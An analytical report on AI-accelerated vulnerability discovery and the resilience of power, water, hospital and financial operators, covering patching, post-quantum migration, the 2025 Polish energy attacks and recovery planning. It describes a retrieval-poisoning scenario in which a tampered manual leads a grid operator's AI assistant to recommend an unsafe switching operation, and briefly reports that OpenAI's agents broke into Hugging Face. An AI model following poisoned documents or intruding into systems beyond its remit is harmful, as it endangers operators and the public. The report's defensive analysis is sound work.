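On 1 May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a surge of urgent updates as AI exposed old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Suppliers had built up technical debt by putting short-term gains ahead of solid products for years. Computer Weekly quotes Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software. The NCSC told organisations to prepare to patch quickly, more often and at scale, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

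Some of the wave arrived within weeks. Anthropic's May update mentions a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft said its own patch numbers would keep growing for some time. October's rush of critical disclosures also fits the warning.

If old flaws eventually run out, as Mozilla expects, the operator in the example needs extra staff for only a few years, though it still has to clear the backlog of patches that builds up in the meantime. If new code keeps introducing flaws to replace them, the operator needs a permanently faster way to install patches.

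### When the patch causes the outage

Installing patches faster can itself cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. Suppose the operator installs its 20 patches a month on the day they arrive, and one in 100 causes an outage. It would then have 2.4 outages a year. If a week of testing reduces the failure rate to one in 500, it would have about one outage every two years.

Testing prevents about 1.9 outages a year, but it also leaves each flaw open for another week. If an attack does as much damage as a bad patch, testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack during that week is below

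$$\frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{500} = 0.8\%$$

per patch. When attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, most patches were probably well under that limit. If they need a few hours, a patch for a system that faces the internet could easily be over it. One for a machine deep inside a separated network might not be.

A single patching deadline for every machine is therefore a poor rule. An operator can install a patch on a few machines a day before the rest, or block outside access to a system while it tests the patch. Banks have less freedom, because regulators require them to test and approve changes before making them. The European Systemic Risk Board acknowledges that these rules keep systems stable but can slow defence. It sees drawbacks in every option. A bank can patch fast and risk an outage, test first and stay exposed in the meantime, or leave the less serious flaws for later.

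### Replacing today's encryption

Encryption is an extreme case, because engineers have had a fix for some time but will still need years to install it. Banks, hospitals and power companies rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key and lets a supplier sign an update so that devices can check it is genuine. The usual methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be hard for both kinds of machine.

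In June 2026 the White House brought forward the American government's deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography. An executive order, *Securing the Nation against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems" to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Even the shortened timetable allows four and a half years for the change in key agreement. Two days later, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, passed the order on to federal departments and agencies, which do not include private operators such as water companies.

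AI then gave the government another reason to hurry. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive systems, called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA described the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). It didn't say which encryption standards the discoveries affect (Alspach, 2026, *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*). Security experts told Alspach that AI might find weaknesses in today's encryption before quantum computers are powerful enough to break it.

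A separate joint statement from the NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the White House's cyber director sounded much calmer, saying that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) compares the two statements, and its headline advises upgrading whatever the threat from AI turns out to be. The statements are compatible if the weaknesses are real but nobody can use them widely yet. Because replacement takes years, an agency that waits until the threat is immediate will start too late.

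Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are while the details remain secret. The AI companies publicly supported the upgrade. Some of them benefit from appearing to have found something important, but the NSA presumably saw more than the public did.

For secret data the timing is even tighter than the deadlines suggest. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Data are safe from this only if

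$$\text{years until replacement} + \text{years the data must stay secret} \leq \text{years until someone breaks the old method}.$$

If a hospital takes four years to replace its encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption must remain secure for 24 years. An upgrade in 2030 does not protect a record that someone copied in 2026, because the copy still uses the old encryption.

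Signatures are different, because an attacker gains nothing by collecting them in advance. But if someone learned to forge them before suppliers had replaced them, the damage could be worse, because the attacker could send out malicious software as a genuine update and devices would install it. Operators could then no longer trust the channel that delivers their patches.

Replacement is slow because the old methods are widespread, including in hardware that nobody can update remotely. CBS News notes that the changes are not always easy, cheap or quick. The NSA advises agencies to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Some industrial equipment will have to stay isolated until its owner replaces it.

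The new methods may need replacing too. Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic said it had found a way for quantum computers to attack post-quantum encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses such research, considers threats of this kind largely hypothetical for now. Still, an operator that is already replacing its encryption would be wise to buy systems that let it change the method again with a software update, so that the next replacement doesn't take another five years.

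## Whether power, water and hospital operators can keep up

Most of the equipment that takes longest to fix is operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and switches. A bank can often keep up by patching faster, but a power or water company may be unable to patch a controller for months, so it relies more on protecting machines that stay vulnerable.

### Why a controller is not an office computer

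An office computer usually lasts three to five years and gets patches every week or month. An industrial controller often stays in place for 15 to 25 years and gets patches once a quarter or once a year, if the manufacturer still makes them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, expects AI to speed up the writing of patches, but warns that plants can't install them as fast as AI finds flaws.

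Operators have few chances to install software updates because the service has to keep running. A bank can restart a server on a Sunday night while another server takes over. A small treatment plant with one control system may have to stop treating water during an update, and if the update fails, engineers may have to restore the whole system before the plant can run again.

Manufacturers and safety rules also delay patching. Engineers approve safety-critical equipment in a particular configuration, so changing the software can mean repeating the approval tests. A manufacturer may also withdraw support from customers who install a patch it hasn't approved.

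Many industrial protocols have no authentication, so a controller obeys a command without checking who sent it. That was reasonable when only machines in the same building could send one. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, writes that people later connected power grids, water systems and hospitals for efficiency and put off dealing with the security trade-offs. An attacker who reaches such a controller doesn't need a vulnerability, so patching won't keep them out.

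### One patch at a bank and at a water company

Suppose a manufacturer fixes a flaw in software that a bank and a water company both use. The bank tests the patch for a week and can install it on any weekend. The water company needs 60 days to get the manufacturer's approval and test the patch on a spare controller, and it stops the pumping station for maintenance only twice a year. If testing and approval take $T$ days and a maintenance window comes every $W$ days, the average time from release to installation is

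$$T + \frac{W}{2}.$$

| Operator | Testing and approval | Time between windows | Average time to install | If AI makes testing and approval ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7 days | 7 days | 10.5 days | 4.2 days |
| Water company | 60 days | 182 days | 151 days | 97 days |

AI cuts the bank's delay by 60% but the water company's by only 36%, because the water company spends most of the time waiting for a maintenance window. A spare pump would help the water company more than AI does. It would let the company do maintenance every month, which would cut the delay to 75 days without any AI.

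An installed patch may do nothing until someone changes a setting. Grid companies use Hitachi's RTU560 controller to monitor and operate remote substations. Version 13.2.1 of its built-in software added a check that any new software carries a valid signature, but operators had to switch it on. The check also had a flaw, which Hitachi fixed in version 13.7.7.

In December 2025 attackers reached these controllers at Polish wind and solar farms. They logged in to an account named "Default" with its factory password and uploaded software that made the controllers restart endlessly. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, lists no version newer than 13.5.2 at the affected sites, and nobody had switched on the check. To block the upload by patching, an operator would have had to install a recent version and switch on the check, but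 changing the password would probably have been enough.

### What slows attackers down

The features that make plants hard to patch can also make them hard to attack. Two water companies may use different controllers, number their valves differently and have different amounts of storage. An attacker who wants to do more than stop a pump has to work out what each command would do at the targeted site.

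Some AI-assisted techniques may carry over from office networks to industrial ones, according to *SoK*, a review of research on frontier AI and critical infrastructure from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). Attackers would still need to know the protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the site. AI makes this knowledge easier to get, especially where manuals are public, but manuals don't include details of a particular site, such as which valve feeds the hospital.

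Many plants also have a separate safety system that will, for example, shut down a boiler if its pressure rises too high, whatever the main controller is doing. This helps only if the system is in fact separate. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a warning from CISA, the American cyber agency, that attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm functions in controllers, creating unsafe conditions without alerting the operators.

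Staff who can work without computers also limit the damage a cyberattack can do. According to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, a Russian cyberattack in December 2015 shut down part of Ukraine's power grid and affected 250,000 people, and a similar attack followed in 2016. In 2015 the attackers opened circuit breakers remotely, and crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A grid with fewer crews, or with equipment that people can't operate manually, would have recovered more slowly.

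### Poland, 29 December 2025

During a spell of snow and cold, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data at wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

| Energy site | How far the attackers got | Effect on equipment | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Controllers and network devices where the farms connect to the grid | Grid companies lost contact and remote control, but the farms kept generating | None |
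| Large heat plant with nearly 500,000 customers | Administrator accounts on the internal network | Security software blocked the program meant to wipe data | None described |
| Smaller heat plant serving 50,000 residents | Controllers for a turbine and for water treatment | Both stopped for a short time | None |

Each farm had a firewall that doubled as a gateway for remote access. The gateway was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second login factor. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many of them. Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, but control of the firewall let the attackers reach every segment.

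The attackers reached the smaller heat plant through a wind farm, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They went from the farm's mobile router into a private mobile network that a grid company uses to communicate with its sites. A configuration error let any device on that network connect to any other. The attackers scanned the network, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to enter the plant's control network.

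The attackers spent a week exploring. Early on 29 December they put several Siemens controllers into stop mode and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* points out that attackers with this kind of access can shut down a plant using normal commands.

At about 7:30 a.m. the staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The interruption was short, although the attackers stayed in the network until after 10 a.m. The resets erased logs that investigators could have used. Staff initially blamed a contractor doing maintenance that day, but CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other sites. If the heat plant had been the only target, its operators might still blame the contractor.

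The attackers could have interrupted generation at the farms, but CERT Polska says that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish system at the time. The same may not be true of an attack on 300 farms. The faulty mobile set-up was common in Poland and, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), appears to be widespread in other countries too.

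Some of the attackers' failures had simple causes. Their attack on the farms, which seems to have been partly automated, went through devices in order of network address, and when it failed on one, it skipped the rest in that part of the network. At the heat plant, they couldn't connect to one manufacturer's motor drives because they tried the wrong port. An AI agent would probably do better in both cases, since it can read an error message and try something else. But where a control-room computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it, and the computer survived. A long random password would also stop an AI agent from guessing its way in.

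Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### The American water attacks

In late July 2026 attackers targeted more than 30 town water systems in Minnesota over two days. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that in the city of Braham they disabled the computerised controls and shut down the well and treatment plant. Most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control. Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine systems, and Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* says that utilities in at least a dozen states had reported incidents to the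 FBI.

The attackers reached the controllers over the internet, then changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords so that operators lost control of them. The attackers in Poland had used the same method on network devices, and it did not require a frontier model in either case. IT Brew's *What should IT take away from cyberattacks on water infrastructure?* reports that American officials had not named a culprit for the water attacks, but investigators suspected hackers based in Iran, and the tactics resembled those of a 2023 campaign.

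Officials in the Minnesota towns said that the water stayed safe, but Mondaq reports flooding, loss of pressure and boil-water notices in the campaign as a whole. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. A utility that measures its impact tolerance only in hours without tap water could stay within that tolerance even when its customers have to boil their water.

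### Who has the staff and the money

CISA has repeatedly warned that water systems often lack the resources and technical capacity for rigorous security, according to Water Online's *From Compliance To Resilience*. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former CISA official writes that operators such as rural electricity co-operatives and regional hospitals have no security team that could run advanced AI tools. Anthropic's Glasswing programme didn't serve these operators, and Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that suppliers of industrial equipment also complained about being left out at first.

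Much of the problem is that small operators have fewer customers to share the cost of security. If a security specialist costs £80,000 a year, a utility serving a million households pays 8p per household for one. A town with 3,000 households pays about £27 per household, and one specialist can't provide cover around the clock. Small operators can therefore be much less secure than large ones even when their managers take the danger just as seriously.

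*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that utilities asked for more resources after the July attacks, and that support grew for both stricter oversight and more funding. Oversight and funding need to increase together, because if an inspector orders a town to monitor its controllers at night, the town has to pay somebody to do it.

Hospitals are in some ways worse placed than water companies. A water crew can often run a pump by hand, but a radiographer can't take scans when the scanner is down. Staff can switch to paper records for a while, but they lose quick access to test results and allergy information. The manufacturer often controls the software on medical machines, so hospitals, like water companies, have to wait for its approval before changing it. Even ordinary computers can be a problem, as they were in the WannaCry attack.

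National rules can make up for some of these weaknesses. Polish grid companies typically require control messages from wind and solar farms to pass through a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an attacker at a farm to reach the grid company's network. The rule didn't cover the mobile router's management page, and the attackers used the router to reach the heat plant. Small farm owners probably wouldn't have thought to use a serial connection or secure the management page on their own, so it matters a lot how complete the grid company's rules are.

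### When operators install AI themselves

Operators are also adding AI to their plants to save money or catch intruders. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and sorted the resulting dangers into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What it means for an operator | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI gives attackers, and to a lesser extent defenders, new abilities | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Tampered data or models arrive through a supplier, or staff paste plant details into an unapproved chatbot | 65 |
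| Cross-system propagation | A fault spreads through shared models, data or automatic decisions | 23 |
| Control authority | Staff are formally in charge but can't understand or override the AI in time | 40 |
| Response capacity | Nobody has the skills or procedures to handle a failure involving AI | 35 |

A source can count under several headings. The numbers measure how much researchers have written on each subject, not how often it causes trouble. The spread of AI failures between systems is especially hard to observe, so the low count in that row doesn't mean such spread is rare.

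Thapa and colleagues give an example of how an attacker could harm a power grid without tampering with its controllers. A grid company uses an AI assistant to look up manuals and maintenance notes. The attacker alters one of these documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The operation strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same wrong information.

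AI installed for protection can also make a disturbance worse. Suppose two AI systems protect neighbouring parts of a grid. The first disconnects a line to relieve an overload, which pushes more current through the second's area, so the second disconnects a line too. Each action is reasonable given what that system can measure, but together they spread the outage faster than a person can step in.

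When researchers test AI tools that detect attacks, they often use recorded data and models they can inspect, while operators deal with old equipment and suppliers who won't explain how their AI works. Tests also tend to measure how accurately a tool detects an attack. Operators care more about the time from the start of an incident to its containment, including the minutes a person spends deciding whether the alarm is real.

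An AI monitor with a false alarm rate that would look excellent in a research paper can still disrupt a treatment plant. Suppose the monitor checks 2,000 commands a day and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones, which is about two false alarms a day. If each one automatically stops a pump, the monitor causes about 730 stoppages a year, far more than any known attacker. If an engineer has to review the alarms first, the response to a real attack at 3 a.m. may be delayed until the engineer wakes up.

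Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what AI can do by itself in high-risk settings. It might be allowed to read plant data but not send commands, or need a person's approval before it acts, and staff should be able to reverse its decisions. These limits are sensible, but they mean AI will speed up defence less in a plant than in an office network. The review's search ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, and the sorting involved judgement, so the review is better evidence about how AI could fail in a plant than about how likely each failure is.

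### Protection without a patch

On 30 July, CISA urged operators to take controllers off the internet, which is the cheapest remedy. Rafe Pilling, of the security company Sophos, told IT Brew that the vast majority of incidents in operational technology come from accidentally exposed systems with default or weak passwords. If that is right, disconnecting these systems and changing their passwords would stop most of today's attacks, however good AI becomes at finding flaws.

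Most substations are unstaffed, so if they are fully disconnected, a crew has to drive out for every adjustment. American agencies therefore also accept remote access through a protected gateway. The attackers got into the Polish wind farms through gateways of this kind, so a gateway needs at least a second login factor and prompt patches.

A one-way link avoids this trade-off where an operator only needs to monitor equipment. The sending device has a transmitter and no receiver, so readings can leave the plant but commands can't come in. This works well for reporting the level of a reservoir, but not for a wind farm that the grid company must be able to switch off. It also doesn't stop a contractor from plugging in an infected laptop.

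Where traffic has to go both ways, operators can restrict which machines talk to each other. CERT Polska advises them to isolate devices on private mobile networks from one another, treat any network they don't control as no safer than the internet, and allow only connections that serve a known purpose. Isolating the devices would have blocked the attackers' route from the wind farm to the heat plant, even with the default password still in use. But an operator shouldn't rely on one firewall for all of this separation, because an attacker who takes over that firewall can remove the separation.

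Monitoring can catch intruders who get past these barriers. Control traffic is repetitive, so the attackers' scan inside the smaller heat plant eight days before the attack should have stood out. At the large heat plant, signs of an intruder appeared months before the attempt to wipe its data, though investigators couldn't confirm that it was the same group.

Small operators could share staff for this monitoring. If 50 towns with 3,000 households each pay for a joint team of five, the cost per household falls from £27 to £2.67, and the team is large enough to cover nights. But the team would also have access to all 50 water systems. An attacker who stole its passwords could repeat July's campaign from a single office, unless the team can only monitor the systems and each town controls its own settings.

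Replacing old equipment fixes more than the other measures but takes the longest. If controllers last 25 years and an operator replaces them at an even rate, it replaces 4% a year, so 80% of the old ones are still in use after five years. The operator can replace the most exposed controllers first, but it still needs the other measures for the rest.

New equipment also needs updates to stay secure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle flaws and supply security updates for a declared support period, with most of its duties applying from 11 December 2027. *Certifying Ghosts* objects that manufacturers assess a product when it goes on sale and again only after a substantial change, while AI can find a new flaw in an unchanged product a week later. The duty to supply updates partly answers that objection, but only while support lasts. If a water company buys a controller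 with ten years of support and keeps it for 25, the company will have to protect it without patches for the last 15.

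## Whether essential services can be restored after a large attack

An operator with machines it can't patch has to be able to rebuild them after an attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant did this quickly, because the attackers had stopped its controllers without destroying them and the backups worked. Recovering from a large attack is harder, because the attack can wipe thousands of machines and leave many operators looking for the same help at once.

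### How a failure spreads

Banks rely on the same cloud companies, operating systems, open-source code and payment networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) therefore worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones that hit many firms at once.

When a common provider fails, its customers lose the service however well they protect their own machines. When banks each run their own copy of the same software, an attacker has to break into every bank separately, which used to limit how many one group could attack in a week. An attacker using AI agents to do this work could exploit the same flaw at many banks before most of them have installed the fix. The effect on the banks' customers would be much like the failure of a common provider.

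An attack on one bank can also leave other banks short of cash, even if their own computers are unaffected. Suppose bank A owes bank B £300 million today, and B needs that money to pay bank C £250 million. An attack stops A's payments. B has only £100 million in spare cash, so it must borrow £150 million by the end of the day or pay C late, which could leave C short as well. The central bank can lend B the money, and Adrian and colleagues want central banks to include cyber attacks in their emergency lending plans. But a loan helps only if the payment system that delivers it is still running. The IMF note cites a technical fault in the Bank of England's system in 2023 and an outage in the euro area's system in February 2025 as cases in which an operational problem reached core markets.

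Customers may also withdraw money from banks that have not been attacked. The European Systemic Risk Board argues that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping. In July it warned that large disruptions could set off runs on companies, or even countries, that people consider less secure, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

The ESRB describes three hypothetical scenarios, without saying how likely they are. In the mildest, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. Only one bank fails, but customers of other small banks move their deposits to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks. In another, foreign intelligence services gain lasting, undetected access to large banks and central banks and copy their secrets. In the most severe, a state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems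 together while spreading false information. The state also leaks its AI model so that criminals can join the attack.

Restoring systems quickly would help most in the most severe case, an attack on the settlement system, because customers can switch banks but have no alternative settlement system. It would help a small bank reassure its depositors, although it wouldn't bring back stolen assets. It would do very little against the spies, since they haven't stopped anything from working.

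### Two outages with known recovery times

In June 2017, hackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. The code, known as NotPetya, spread by itself through a Windows flaw and used passwords it collected to reach machines where the flaw had been patched. It scrambled the disks of infected machines and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data.

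The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 also began with an update, but this one was accidentally faulty. Windows computers that received it crashed, and most crashed again when restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so in many cases someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete a file by hand.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike update, 2024 |
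|---|---|---|
| Machines hit | About 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs at the shipping company Maersk alone | 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide |
| State of the data | Destroyed | Intact |
| Time to restore | Ten days for Maersk to reinstall its machines | Six days until more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running |
| Cost | $250–300 million for Maersk, about $10 billion worldwide | More than $5 billion for the 500 largest American companies |

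Maersk gave the figures for its own machines and losses, and the White House estimated NotPetya's worldwide cost. For the 2024 event, Microsoft counted the computers that crashed, CrowdStrike reported the recovery, and the ESRB quotes an estimate of the cost. The cost estimates for the two events cover different groups of victims, so they don't show which event was worse.

The CrowdStrike failure hit far more machines than NotPetya did at Maersk, but most were back within a week because the repair was simple and thousands of IT departments could do it at the same time. Maersk had to reinstall everything. It also needed some luck, because NotPetya had wiped its domain controllers, the servers that check who can log in to what, and the company had no usable backup of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline before the attack.

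For those ten days Maersk's staff worked largely by hand, and its chairman later said that volumes fell by only about 20%. Judged by how much service continued, that is a fairly good result for a company that had lost nearly all its computers. A bank would find it harder to work by hand because its customers' balances exist only as records, whereas a port worker can read the number on a container.

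### Rebuilding from empty machines

Bailey's letter asked financial firms to prepare for bare-metal restoration. The details differ from firm to firm, but the order is roughly this:

1. Engineers disconnect the damaged network, keep copies of it for investigators and find out how and when the attacker got in.
2. They set up a separate, clean network with new or fully erased machines. They also check the firmware, the software built into the hardware, because an intruder can hide there.
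3. They rebuild the system that controls logins, with new passwords and keys for everyone. Nothing else can be trusted until this works.
4. They install operating systems and applications from verified originals, and close the hole the attacker used.
5. They choose a backup from before the damage began, check it and load the data.
6. They work out what has happened since that backup and compare their records with those of customers and other firms.
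7. They test the service and reconnect it to partners, who will want evidence that it is safe.

Ordinary backups can fail in several ways. Many firms keep them on the same network as everything else, so an intruder with an administrator's password can delete them before attacking other systems. A mirrored copy, which repeats each change on a second machine within seconds, protects against a fire but also copies errors, such as a false account balance. Some backups contain the data but not the settings, keys or login system needed to use it, as Maersk discovered.

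An intruder can also wait until all the backups date from after the break-in. If a bank keeps 30 days of copies and the attacker has been inside for 60, every copy may contain the attacker's tools. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruder. Reinstalling the software from originals removes hidden tools, but it doesn't repair data the attacker has been changing for those 60 days.

The age of a backup matters even when the backup is clean. Suppose a payments company handles 1.2 million payments a day. If its last clean backup is six hours old, staff have to reconstruct 300,000 payments. If it is ten days old, they have to reconstruct 12 million, and some of the other firms whose records they need may be rebuilding too.

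Copying the data also takes time. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, 500 terabytes need

$$\frac{500 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10 \times 10^{9}} = 400{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or more than four and a half days, before anyone has checked a single account. A firm that has never tried it may learn this only during the attack.

British regulators described better methods in October 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), firms had prepared to rebuild critical applications and to restore critical data from immutable backups, which nobody can change or delete for a set period. These backups don't help if the data was already wrong when the bank copied it. The most mature firms measured their impact tolerance by the number of users and the value and volume of payments affected, as well as by time. This is sensible because restoring a bank's ten largest payments first may prevent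 more harm than restoring 10,000 small ones.

In the UK National Risk Register's scenario for financial infrastructure, restoration takes several years, compared with ten days at Maersk. The scenario is a worst case for officials to plan around, not a forecast. Differences between the systems help explain the gap. Maersk could buy standard PCs and install standard software, while a national settlement system is largely custom-built, and every balance in it must match the records of the firms that use it. If those records are also damaged, there may be nothing reliable to check the balances against.

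### Thirty firms and five teams

A firm's recovery plan usually assumes that outside specialists will come when it calls. Suppose a team of them can restore one firm in three days, and an attack takes down 30 firms that have only five such teams between them. With $F$ firms, $K$ teams and $d$ days per firm, the last firm is back after

$$\left\lceil \frac{F}{K} \right\rceil \times d = \frac{30}{5} \times 3 = 18 \text{ days}.$$

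The brackets mean that fractions are rounded up. If each firm has an impact tolerance of four days, only five of the 30 meet it, although all 30 could truthfully have told their regulator that they can recover in three days.

| Situation | Last firm restored | Firms restored within four days |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams, three days per firm | Day 18 | 5 |
| 15 teams, three days per firm | Day 6 | 15 |
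| Five teams, one day per firm | Day 6 | 20 |
| Five teams, but 20 firms can restore themselves in three days | Day 6 | 25 |
| 30 teams, three days per firm | Day 3 | 30 |

Keeping 30 teams on call for an event that may never come would be very expensive. It is cheaper to have firms that can rebuild their own systems without help, since they recover on time and leave the teams free for other firms. But this requires staff who have practised, and small firms often don't have them. Adrian and colleagues make a similar point about poorer countries, which rely on the same global technology as rich ones but have fewer specialists and often buy custom software from small suppliers.

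The order in which firms are restored also matters. If one of the 30 firms runs the payment system that the other 29 use, and it is restored last, none of the others can make payments through that system for 18 days, however early they were restored themselves. A government would presumably want the payment firm restored first. But specialists work for the clients who hired them, and the payment firm may not have signed a contract with the right company.

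AI may shorten parts of a restoration. *When machines attack* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. This speeds up the first step, finding out what the attacker did, but it doesn't speed up copying the data or settle a dispute between two banks over a balance.

The example is harsher than the CrowdStrike failure, in which firms could make the repair themselves, and it leaves out workarounds such as taking cash. But in the example the teams never get tired, no firm needs a second repair, and all five teams are free when the attack begins. In October, a rush of critical disclosures strained the real specialists even without an attack on this scale.

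### What financial authorities ask of firms

During 2026, financial authorities have asked firms in growing detail to improve how they recover from disruption. In May, the UK government, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that firms should be able to recover quickly, and referred them to the October 2025 practices. They also told firms to consider systems that suppliers no longer support when deciding what to spend. The FCA notes at the end that the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations.

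The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was firmer. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that on 7 July the ECB gave 110 of them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The plans had to cover faster patching, old systems, outside suppliers, crisis management and recovery. The ECB intended to examine each plan and compare them across the sector, but planned no penalties. It also postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September to February to free bank staff for the work, which suggests that some banks have few people to do both.

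Smaller banks were not on the list. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) predicts that national supervisors will ask them for something similar. Until that happens, smaller banks, which criminals target in the ESRB's mildest scenario, are under less pressure to prepare than large ones.

Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but preferred another method. "It's not about issuing edicts," he told reporters, according to CNA. He wanted supervisors and banks to meet and share what they knew about vulnerabilities. A deadline gives the supervisor a comparable document from every bank, including those that would rather not discuss their weaknesses. Bailey's method may produce franker answers, and it can address flaws that several banks share, which no single bank's plan will fix. Neither method shows whether a bank can rebuild its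 ledger, which only an actual rebuild can show.

On 19 November the British regulators published a draft that goes further on recovery. They expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without backups that an attacker may have compromised, according to The Paypers (2026). Bailey had asked for something similar in August. The draft applies to banks, insurers, payment systems and other firms, which have until 26 February 2027 to comment.

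According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), the draft creates no new rules, but the regulators expect it to prompt firms to review their arrangements and repair gaps. The regulators therefore seem to expect that some firms do not fully meet the existing rules. Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, said that operational and cyber resilience would carry materially greater weight in its supervision.

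The regulators published the draft after firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, 52% more than in the previous peak month of the past year and a half, which implies an earlier peak of about 25. The only higher total in five years was 49 in June 2023, when criminals were exploiting a flaw in one shared file-transfer program, MOVEit (Colliander, 2026, *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar*). Monthly totals this small fluctuate, and the October figure doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI or how many firms had trouble restoring a service.

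Firms seem to be paying attention. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 88% of respondents expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that 64% named vulnerability management and patching as the area of cyber resilience that had gained most attention from managers because of frontier AI. That leaves at most 36% for everything else, including recovery. Patching is urgent, so this may be a reasonable choice for 2026, but it means that managers are mostly working on patching faster, while the regulators' newest demand concerns continuity of service.

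### What is known about compliance

The best available figure comes from the ECB's annual review of banks, which found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of them and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). A weakness could be an old server or a missing document, so a bank with one may still be able to recover from an attack. But large banks are among the best-funded operators of critical services, so a small water company is unlikely to do better.

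Supervisors also need to know which suppliers firms have in common. Araullo's *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* reports that more than 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. From 18 March 2027, British firms will have to report incidents under new common rules and tell regulators about their important suppliers. The FCA cited outages at Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare among the reasons for the rules, according to The Stack.

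With those reports, a regulator could learn before a supplier fails that 30 firms rely on it. The EU already requires many financial firms to keep registers of their suppliers. The ESRB expects the registers to help, but warns that some institutions are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, such as a company whose code a cloud provider uses.

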